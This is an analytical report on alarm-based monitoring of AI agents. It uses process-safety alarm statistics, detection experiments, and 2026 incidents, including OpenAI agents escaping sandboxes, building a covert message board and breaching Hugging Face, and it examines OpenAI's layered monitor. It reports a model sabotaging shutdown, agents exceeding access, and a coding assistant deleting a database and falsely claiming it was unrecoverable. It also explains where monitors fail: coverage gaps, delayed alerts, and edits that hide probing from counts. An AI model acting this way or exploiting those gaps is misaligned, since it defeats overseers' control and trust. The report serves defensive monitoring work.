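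A target of one alarm every ten minutes allows 144 a day. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares that with daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. According to Emerson, which sells control systems, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies that sat on the committees, rather than on precise experiments.

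Too many alarms can overwhelm operators, as happened before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in July 1994. Yokogawa's *Too Much Information* quotes the official investigation, which found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds. At times that morning they did nothing but acknowledge alarms. Computer security has a milder version of this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of analysts experience burnout.

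By the plant standard, one agent's 78 daily false alarms would take up more than half of an operator's capacity, and two agents would exceed it. If the million sessions represent a month's work, reviewing the 1,010 or so alarms at ten minutes each would take 168 hours, which is about one full-time job. If the sessions all took place in one day, the firm would need 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Even with a month to review them, the reviewer would have to pick out each real alarm from about 105 false ones.

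Ten minutes is probably too little time to handle an alarm about an agent. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls for every alarm to have a defined response. Plant engineers can define one because they know what a high tank level means, but someone reviewing a baseline alarm first has to find out what happened. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the targets to their circumstances.

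### Ways to reduce the load

Requiring several quantities to pass their limits in the same minute can cut false alarms. With 20 quantities, requiring any two to do so reduces the 78 false alarms a day to about two, and requiring three reduces them to about one a month. But these figures hold only if the quantities are independent. A large legitimate job raises requests, spending and traffic together, so requiring all three to pass their limits adds little. Traffic and refused permissions are a better pair, since they usually have different harmless causes.

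The same dependence shows up in the million sessions. The table assumes that each monitor alone flags 95% of bad sessions and 0.1% of good ones, and that the two monitors detect bad sessions independently.

| Arrangement | False alarms | True alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Two must agree, with independent false alarms | 1 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Two must agree, with half their false alarms in common | 500 | 9.0 | 1.8% |
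| One monitor, then triage that closes 95% of false alarms and 10% of true ones | 50 | 8.6 | 15% |

Requiring signals to agree also means missing harm that shows up in only one of them. A count of new domains could have revealed the leak of the invented firm's customer list, but a rule that needed a second signal might not have raised an alarm.

Evidence can also build up over a session. The odds that a session is bad start at about 1 to 100,000, and each event multiplies them by how much more common that event is in bad sessions than in good ones. If another attempt after a refused permission is ten times as common in bad sessions, five such attempts make the odds even, and a sixth makes them ten to one that the session is bad. A CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes "waiting-time policies", because acting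 on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

Waiting for more evidence gives harm more time to happen, and an agent that does its damage in one step leaves no evidence to accumulate beforehand. Multiplying the pieces of evidence together is also valid only if they are independent. If one wrongly set permission causes five further attempts, those attempts provide little more evidence than one would.

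Ranking alarms by possible damage puts the important ones in front of a reviewer first, though it does not reduce the number of alarms. An alarm with a 1% chance of preventing a $1 million loss is worth $10,000 in expectation, while one with a 30% chance of preventing a $500 loss is worth $150. Srikumar and Nguyen say that firms currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and want them to choose based on risk instead. Firms would then monitor an agent that checks loan applications more closely than one that summarises meeting notes.

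The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the damage in advance. Partnership on AI classes actions in a sandboxed or test environment as reversible. That is usually reasonable, but OpenAI's agents were in a security evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face. An alarm's ranking therefore has to change when an agent gains new permissions or reaches a new network. Low-ranked alarms also need occasional review, because small losses can add up to a large one.

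Automated triage puts a second check between the monitor and the person. A test that needs little computing examines everything, and one that needs more, often an AI model that reads the session, examines only what the first one flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this arrangement for classifiers that check its models' outputs, and cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. These figures do not measure how many violations either stage missed.

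In the table, triage cuts the reviewer's work from about 1,010 alarms to 59, but it also closes about one of the real alarms. If one of the 951 closed alarms is real, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including it. Running test sessions with known misbehaviour through triage and counting how many it closes is more informative. The first test also has to be sensitive, because triage never examines what that test misses.

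### Five levels of response

If every alarm stopped the agent, a firm would soon switch the monitor off. The response to each alarm can instead depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm is possible.

| Response | Typical trigger | What happens | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One reading slightly past its limit | The monitor stores the alarm and counts it towards later ones | Storage |
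| Look closer | Repeated or agreeing signals | The system logs more detail, and triage or a person reviews the session | Computing and review time |
| Reduce permissions | A plausible route to serious harm | The credential service withdraws payments, outside messages or new domains | Some tasks fail |
| Pause | Strong evidence, or no time for a review | The system holds the agent before its next action and preserves its state | Work waits |
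| Stop | Confirmed misbehaviour, or danger too great to wait | Operators revoke credentials, close the network exit and end everything the agent started | Lost work and a restart |

An automatic response is worthwhile when the chance that an alarm is real, multiplied by the harm the response would prevent, exceeds the cost of the response. If a pause costs $50 and would prevent a $100,000 leak, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.05%. The monitor in the example easily meets that threshold, even though 99% of its alarms are false. A full stop that costs $20,000 would require a chance above 20%. The base-rate problem therefore matters most for people's attention and costly responses, and much less for cheap responses that a machine can reverse.

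However, these chances and losses are estimates, and a pause can itself do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so operators need to decide beforehand where each task can safely stop. They also need a way to lift restrictions after a false alarm, or repeated false alarms would gradually strip agents of permissions they need.

Process safety suggests a limit on how much risk reduction to credit to human reviewers. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* defines the safety function as including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses to act. If a company claims that such a function reduces the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten, HSE treats it as a safety instrumented system, for which the good practice is IEC 61511. A firm that expects its reviewers to stop 99 of every 100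 dangerous sessions is claiming a hundredfold reduction. In a refinery, a staffed alarm desk would be far from enough proof of that claim.

### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm prevents harm only if

detection delay + response time < time until the harm is done

Response time includes the wait in a queue, the review, and the delay before a decision takes effect. Suppose an alarm sounds two minutes after misbehaviour begins, waits 20 minutes in the queue, takes ten minutes to review, and leads to a block one minute later. The misbehaviour lasts 33 minutes, compared with three if the alarm triggers the block automatically. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the share prevented is 1 − t/T, where t is the time from the start of the misbehaviour to the block and T is the time the full harm would take.

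| Harm | Time it takes | Prevented by a person | Prevented automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| One irreversible payment | 1 second | None | None |
| Copying 2 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | None | None |
| Sending 3,000 emails, one a second | 50 minutes | 34% | 94% |
| Copying 20 gigabytes at a steady rate | 10 hours | About 95% | Over 99% |

An alarm raised after a leak comes too late to prevent it, but the firm can still limit the damage by replacing stolen passwords and warning customers. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before it was caught. An alarm during those two hours could only have shortened the exposure.

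HSE advises plants to set alarm levels early enough for operators to respond before the situation escalates. That helps with gradual changes, but a single payment has no earlier stage to detect. Firms can also slow the harm. Holding large payments for an hour leaves time to cancel them, since the response takes 33 minutes. Limiting outgoing data to 10 megabits a second makes the 2-gigabyte copy take about 27 minutes, so the automatic block would stop 89% of the data from being copied. Both measures also slow legitimate work. Actions that no delay can make safe need approval beforehand.

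The response to a loss of control has to take effect before the agent can defeat it, for example by gaining administrator rights over the credential service. The agent may reach that point before it has harmed anyone, so an alarm about a change in privileges deserves a faster response than the immediate damage alone would justify.

### Seven indicators and a warning scale

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider warnings on a much larger scale, using a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. In this method, an indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators, some much easier to detect from outside records than others.

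| Indicator | Meaning | What records outside the agent might show |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Little, unless the plan leads to unusual actions |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, operators or weak oversight | Who received messages, but seldom their effect |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | A conflict between the agent's account and the records |
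| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Changes to shutdown programs, or unauthorised copies |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Gaining tools, access or data beyond set limits | New connections, permissions and spending |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation | Odd routes to a result, or nothing unusual |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment during deployment | Distance from a fixed baseline |

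All seven have appeared in experiments, other research or deployed systems, according to the report. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In a 2025 incident, a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. An independent record of the deletion would have shown that claim to be false, even without a baseline.

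The warning scale combines such cases into six levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or deployment |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployment, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators together |
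| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

These levels rate the state of the field and are not alarm limits for one agent. The field could be at level 3 because of incidents elsewhere while a firm's own agent behaves perfectly, or at level 1 when a dangerous agent appears. The scale is also open to interpretation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the deleted database to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the case involved concealment and harm. That matches most of the conditions for level 4, but they also call the event isolated, which points to level 2. They don't say which level the field is at now.

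A firm can still use the scale as a rough guide to how common misbehaviour is. If bad sessions rose from 10 to 100 per million, the share of real alarms in the opening example would rise from 0.9% to 8.7%, and it would make sense to review more alarms. But the levels don't include such rates, so the firm would have to estimate the increase itself.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and allow effective human oversight, and it requires organisations that use them to monitor how they work. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such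 as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. The invented firm's price-collecting agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must also have a process and a plan for monitoring them after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the plan, but it must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

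Providers of general-purpose models, the kind that power most agents, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act sets no numerical alarm limit for any of these systems, or maximum number of alarms per reviewer.

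## What did monitoring catch and miss in experiments and in the incidents of 2026?

Experiments show that an alarm rule tuned on one model can fail on the next, and that one short run often holds too little data for a reliable alarm. In the incidents of 2026, discovery took from 15 minutes to more than two months. The best-documented delay was the time OpenAI took to trace the July breach of Hugging Face to its own agents. It resulted more from monitors that nobody had switched on and early signs that did not reach the people who could act than from insensitive monitors.

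### Alarm rules that did not transfer

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested ordinary alarm rules on language models that kept track of budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones over 100 turns. Each turn reported some events and asked one question, and a separate program calculated the correct answer. Şenol planted faults by changing the difficulty of the questions on a schedule in 18 of the 30 dialogues for each model. In the other 12, the difficulty stayed the same, so any alarm was false.

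The main rule was a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test on average accuracy over the latest 20 turns. Şenol developed it on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. An alarm within 33 turns of a change counted as a detection. The rule caught 6 of the 18 changed dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B.

A second rule compared the logical coherence of the model's reasoning with a baseline. For Llama, it raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 changed dialogues (61%) and 6 of the 12 unchanged ones (50%), so an alarm was almost no evidence of a change. It worked better for Gemma, raising an alarm in 16 of the 18 changed dialogues (89%), but it still gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged ones (25%).

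The first monitor's design caused part of the failure. The monitor had to fill its 20-turn window and then ignored the first 20 values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later removed this delay by comparing single readings with a fixed baseline from the first 30 turns. The revised CUSUM caught 13, 14 and 15 of the 18 changed dialogues for the three models. It raised no false alarms on GPT-4o-mini, the model used to set its limits, but 3 in 12 dialogues on Llama.

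The revised rule also needed the correct answers, which a deployed system seldom has. The same method applied to coherence, which doesn't need them, caught only 5, 5 and 8 of 18. The tests used conversations rather than agents at work, and the monitors were designed to detect falling accuracy, not misbehaviour. The results are still a reason to recalculate alarm limits whenever the model behind an agent changes.

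### A failure that looked like stability

The experiment also produced a failure nobody had planted. In the runs described above, the models received a correct summary of the current state at each turn. When they instead worked from the full transcript, including their own earlier replies, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy.

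No baseline could help, because the decline began at the first turn and left no healthy period to measure. Other measurements of the same conversations were reassuring. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Logical coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong state can still reason from it coherently and repeatably. An alarm for falling stability would not have gone off, and an alarm for any change in stability would not have shown whether the answers were getting better or worse. An operator who wants to know whether an agent has lost track of stock should therefore compare its figures with the warehouse ledger rather than rely on the stability of its answers.

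### How much data an alarm needs

Şenol also calculates the smallest fall in success rate that a simple monitor can reliably detect. Let p₀ be the success rate before the change and p₁ the rate after it, and let the monitor average W answers from each of m dialogues. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the fall must be at least

( 1.64 × √( p₀(1 − p₀) ) + 0.84 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) ) ) / √( m × W )

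With a success rate of 80% and 20 answers from one dialogue, the smallest fall a monitor can reliably detect is 24 percentage points. With six dialogues it is 10 points, and with eighteen it is 5. If the monitor checks 67 times instead of once, each check needs a stricter limit, and the figure for one dialogue rises to 38 points. The formula assumes independent answers, so real monitors can detect only larger falls. In simulations of the detectors Şenol used, a single dialogue gave 80% detection only for falls of about 50 points, while the planted changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points.

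Pooling similar agents is the obvious remedy, but it can hide one bad agent among good ones. If one of eighteen agents falls by 50 points, the pooled average falls by less than 3.

Small experiments also say little about false alarms. When Şenol pooled six dialogues at a time, the CUSUM detected every planted pattern in both test models, with no false alarm in two unchanged groups for one model and one in two for the other. If a rule stays silent in n unchanged runs, its true false-alarm rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as

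1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 78% for two runs and 22% for twelve. A tester would need about 3,000 quiet runs without an alarm to show that a monitor flags no more than 0.1% of good sessions, the rate in the earlier example of a million sessions.

Most detector experiments fall far short of that, and they usually test for faults the researchers planted themselves, like the phrase in the five-agent simulation by Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt. Shukla found in 2025 that adaptive limits react faster than static ones, but a faster rule can still fail to transfer to new settings. In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, the US standards institute NIST describes the lack of validated monitoring methods as a problem for the whole field.

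### Who noticed the incidents

In the incidents, unlike in the experiments, agents exceeded their limits without anyone planting the behaviour. The incidents are few, and the evidence comes mostly from the companies' own accounts. The rows on the Medicare portal and the police tip are based on press reports.

| Event | Who noticed, and how | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents start an unauthorised message board, 12 May | An internal team saw some of the activity in late May | About two weeks; 68 days to the alert that led to a full investigation |
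| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; an OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to the agents | 8 days to OpenAI's alert, 9 until it made the connection |
| Access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | At least 44 days |
| A false police tip | Anthropic | Reportedly 72 days |
| A model in training reaches the internet, 20 September | OpenAI's monitors, and a person three minutes later | Reportedly within 15 minutes |

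The September case is the only one in which a monitor for misbehaviour raised the alarm soon after the activity began. The model had used DNS lookups, which turn internet names into addresses, to escape an environment that OpenAI had designed to be isolated. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

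People discovered some other escapes because the agents revealed them. According to the newsletter thezvi, models that left their sandboxes had largely done so to report that they had finished a task. These discoveries depended on luck, because an agent with a reason to stay quiet would not send such a message.

The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Escapes that are still undiscovered have no known delay, so typical delays may be longer than these. Similarly, Bouke (2026) argues in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that if agents conceal some of their attempts, estimates based on the records will understate how often agents overstep.

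### Eight weeks of signs before the breach

The Hugging Face case has the fullest public record. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages. On 26 May an agent made Artifactory send a request to the open internet. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and by 4 July their activity was so heavy that the service stopped working.

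The outage served as a crude alarm, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. It blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials, and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. On 8 July, the day the rebuild was completed, agents regained internet access and started a new board, and three days later they had access to Hugging Face's systems.

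The responders had treated an agent problem as an infrastructure problem. As early as late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance. A more sensitive detector would not have fixed this, because one team had already seen the behavior but the information had not reached the people deciding how to respond.

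The alert that finally led to the agents came on 19 July, when security monitoring flagged unusual calls to identity services, which issue and check credentials. Nobody had to read the agents' reasoning to raise the alert, which is evidence for watching records outside the transcript. But it came eight days after the breach, on the same day the agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI does not say whether the monitoring system compared the calls with past activity or applied a fixed rule, so the alert is at most a possible example of a baseline alarm.

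### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read the chain of thought, but it did not run them on the evaluations in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The evaluations also lacked the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic reviews that serve as safeguards when customers use the models. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same benchmark.

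Monitors can only catch misbehaviour in the traffic they cover. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, outside researchers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If misbehaviour is spread evenly across all traffic, a monitor that catches 95% of it in the covered traffic would catch between 71% and 89% overall. But misbehaviour can be concentrated in the traffic that isn't covered. The July attack on Hugging Face took place entirely in work that the monitors did not cover, so they detected none of it.

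METR's estimate applies to the monitoring system before OpenAI expanded it. The company now requires monitoring of every training run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model line at the time of the change. It also requires monitoring of all internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. In August it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models do.

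### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the expanded system. It has four automated layers of triage, ordered from least to most resource-intensive, followed by a human response.

| Layer | Evidence | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flag anything that might be a problem, at the price of false alarms |
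| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Look for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's available history and the purpose of its task | Reconstruct what happened, if necessary by running code in isolation |
| 3: automated investigation | The transcript, network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents | Decide whether to alert a person |

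Activation probes are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it produces text. OpenAI is still studying whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. NDTV Profit reports that the main training runs and Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer.

For those two kinds of work, the layer 1 reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn can delay the check, and OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. One looks for security problems that need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, and the other looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

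Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including evaluations, training runs and Codex. For other work, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly. Where such alerts are switched on, the most urgent usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. A version for customers' use of the most capable models can also pause a conversation, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

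Most of this system is in-band, since the reviewer and the investigative agent read text that the monitored agent wrote. The probes are harder to classify because their data come from the agent's own processing, but the agent does not write them as it would write a log. Only layer 3 compares the transcript with records such as network logs, and it receives only cases that earlier layers have found suspicious. If the system works as described, strange network traffic behind an innocent-looking transcript would be caught only if it set off a separate security alert, as the identity calls did on 19 July.

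The layers also check whether conduct is wrong, not whether it is unusual for that agent. The nearest thing to a historical baseline is in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which describes how the company tracks the number of misalignment flags across training steps to find new behaviours and relapses. A control chart could use that number directly, but the flags come from the transcript reviewers, so a change in the reviewer could look like a change in the agent. The number could also fall because reasoning has become harder to read. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the model card for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

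### The replay of the July records

OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The company believes its staff would have had time to step in before the agents reached outside services.

The result makes it plausible that running the monitors in July would have prevented the breach. It is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI built this system after studying the event. The company wrote in August that, with the benefit of hindsight, it had improved its monitor's ability to recognise "the types of behavior that occurred in the incident". Detecting a case that the designers have already studied is an easy test. Şenol's rules passed a similar one when they did well on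 the model used to set their limits.

The replay also has no false-alarm figure, so a monitor that flagged every agent in every evaluation would have passed too. OpenAI has published no detection rates for the system as a whole. It says monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two sibling models, but acknowledges that it had optimised the instructions for Sol, which explains part of the difference.

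Counting September's live detection, the system has two known successes. Even if both had been fair and independent trials, the miss rate could still be as high as 78% by Şenol's formula. They were not fair trials, because one was a rerun of a known case and nobody knows how many escapes the live system missed. The September detection is better evidence than the rerun, because the outcome was not known when the monitors ran.

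It is also unclear where the replay starts. According to the August timeline, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, at least 48 hours before they entered Hugging Face on 11 July. An alert half an hour after they regained access would have come about two days before they entered Hugging Face, so "more than 30 hours" is either a cautious figure or measured from a later step. Either way, it does not cover the earlier escapes in May and June.

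An alert also needs someone to receive it. OpenAI says that false alarms prevent it from keeping urgent alerts on around the clock for all work. Only alerts about the main training runs can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts about other work go out during office hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are switched off. The July attack came from an evaluation, and 11 July was a Saturday. Inferring from the published rules, an alert about an evaluation late on a Friday could wait until Monday morning, some 60 hours, which is longer than a lead of 30 hours. An automatic pause would prevent this problem, and OpenAI is working on one that takes effect if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

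### From an alert to a stopped agent

Bouke's model shows why an alert that nobody acts on is worth so little. It treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. Each attempt can end the run by finishing the task, by stopping safely or by escaping the agent's limits, and otherwise the agent tries again. Let s, g and e be the chances of those three endings at each attempt, and let d be the chance that a monitor ends the run. If the chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

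( e / h ) × ( 1 − (1 − h)^K ), where h = s + g + e + d

If an agent cannot complete a task within its limits, and on each attempt has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of giving up, the probability that it escapes within 50 attempts is 32%. A monitor that ends the run in 8% of attempts cuts this to 10%, while one that only records what happens doesn't change it, however accurate its records are.

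Even a 10% chance of escape per agent is high when many agents run at once. With 20 independent agents, the chance that at least one escapes is 88%. The July agents were far from independent, since one agent's discovery could help all the others, and this calculation doesn't account for how much that raised the risk.

The impossible task is close to what happened. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Per task, that makes a never-solved one about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved:

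( 93 / 198 ) / ( 7 / 700 ) ≈ 47

Bouke found the same pattern, in a weaker form, across 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026. In six, the agent could not complete its task within its limits, and in thirteen it carried on where it could have stopped. But the reports differ in what they record, and five leave out stopping behaviour. Among 102 published safety evaluations, only 20 recorded both safe stopping and violations of the limits, and none recorded everything needed to estimate the model's probabilities. Operators therefore have no published rates for estimating how much a monitor reduces the risk.

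### Signals that a baseline alarm might have caught

Nobody has published a test of a baseline alarm on the July records. The analysis below is inferred from OpenAI's account of the events and, like the replay, benefits from hindsight.

| Recorded event | Possible quantity, from records outside the agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notes left in the package service, from 12 May | Uploads and new directories from sandboxes that should only download | Other users may upload legitimately |
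| Internet access through the service, from 26 May | Destinations that the service had never contacted before | The exit log names the service, not the agent |
| Administrator rights, 26 June | Changes in privileges | Too rare to chart, so a fixed rule works better |
| Heavy use before the outage of 4 July | Requests per hour to the service | A new experiment can cause the same rise |

Uploads look like the most promising signal of traffic between agents. OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to the service so that models could install software, which normally means downloading. If uploads from sandboxes were close to zero before May, counting them could have raised an alarm within the first days, without anyone having to understand the messages. The count would have had to cover the names of directories as well as files, because in July the agents wrote messages in the names themselves.

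Repeated attempts after a refusal are a likely second signal. In its review of a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, OpenAI found rising rates of searching for hidden files, inspecting network settings and probing the limits of tools. Many of these attempts probably ended in an error or a refused permission, which a gateway can count. But OpenAI measured the rise by reading chains of thought and did not report how many attempts were refused. A count of refusals would also miss forbidden actions that the environment allows, as it did in 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined.

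The choice of baseline would have mattered a great deal, because the rates of probing and unauthorised messages climbed during training and a rolling baseline could have climbed with them. If OpenAI had used the invented firm's sixty-day window when it restarted the evaluations on 8 July, the window would have begun on 9 May, three days before the first note on the message board. Almost all of its "normal" history would have come from the period when agents were already misusing the service. As far as anyone knows, only a baseline from before 12 May would have been free of that misuse.

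OpenAI could have known before the July evaluations which tasks no model had ever solved. It could have set a separate baseline for computing time on those tasks, with a limit beyond which the agent had to stop. Because OpenAI's agents drove the incident mainly in runs with a very large amount of reasoning, such a limit would have targeted the conditions under which the trouble arose. It would also have interrupted agents that were merely persistent, which is a real drawback in an evaluation meant to find out what a model can do.

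Baselines would have helped less with the other incidents. A false police tip can be a single message, which no message count would reveal. An alarm for new recipients might catch it, unless the agent wrote to strangers every day. For the escape of 20 September, a rule against any exchange of data with an outside server would probably have worked better than statistics, because an isolated environment has no reason to make such exchanges.

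## What happens when alarms shape how the agent is trained or engineered?

If developers keep changing an agent until it stops triggering alarms, they may get an agent that behaves well, or one that misbehaves in ways the monitor does not measure. The second outcome can happen without anyone intending it, just from using alarms to decide which versions to keep. The drop in alarms then makes the agent look safer than it is.

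### A loop that needs no intent

Suppose the hypothetical firm's price-collecting agent has begun probing computers unrelated to prices, and its daily domain count exceeds the limit of 25.

1. The alarm goes off, and an engineer confirms that the agent had no reason to contact those computers.
2. The engineer edits the prompt, swaps the model or changes the reward, the score that training teaches a model to increase.
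3. The firm tries the new version for a week. If the alarm goes off again, the engineer makes another edit.
4. The first version that raises no alarm goes into service, and its readings enter the next baseline.

An edit can stop the alarm by ending the probing, or by bringing the count below 25 while the probing continues. For example, the new version might work more slowly and spread the same contacts over more days. A week without alarms looks the same in both cases, but a monthly total of new domains would differ.

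Say each edit has a 5% chance of ending the probing, a 20% chance of only hiding it from the daily count, and a 75% chance of changing nothing. The engineer needs four edits on average, and the chance that the chosen version has really stopped probing is

5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

The odds are invented, but the formula works for any odds. The outcome depends on how much easier it is to lower the count than to end the misbehaviour. More patience would not help the engineer, because the search ends with either kind of successful edit. The monitor is also no longer useful for detecting this fault, because it now misses any version that still probes.

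OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a loop with some of these features. A model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Pausing and repairing was the right response, but the test has the same weakness as the replay of the July records, because OpenAI had already used those failures to guide its repairs.

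### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen because the measure was only ever a proxy, or because pressure to improve it breaks its link with what it stood for.

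A count of domains is a proxy for probing. Suppose that, across many candidate versions of an agent, the alarm score and the harm both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ between them. If a version's score is k standard deviations below average, its expected harm is ρ × k standard deviations below average. The lowest score among ten versions is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below average, so with ρ = 0.5, that version's expected harm is only about 0.8 standard deviations below average. For the lowest score among 1,000 versions, the figures are 3.2 and 1.6. Choosing the version with the lowest score still reduces expected harm, but by only half as many standard deviations as it reduces the score. A firm that knows the correlation can allow for this.

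Optimisation pressure changes the correlation. The count tracked probing because agents that probed did so by contacting many computers in a day. Hundreds of edits, or a training process that rewards a low count, will favour versions that keep the count low and continue probing. The correlation of 0.5 came from the old versions and no longer describes the new ones, so lowering the count further may not reduce harm. A developer needs a second measure of harm to check. If harm keeps falling, but more slowly than the alarms, the alarm is an imperfect proxy. If harm levels off while alarms keep falling, the alarm has probably stopped tracking harm.

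That second measure has to be a reserved one, which developers never tune the agent against. The firm could reserve the volume of data sent to new domains, for instance, and keep it from the engineer who makes the edits. Suppose it detects 90% of the versions that still probe but have a low domain count. With the same odds as before, the possible outcomes are:

| Use of the reserved measure | Repaired agent enters service | Probing agent enters service | Firm learns that the repair failed |
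|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| One test at the end | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| A second target for the edits | 71% | 29% | 0% |

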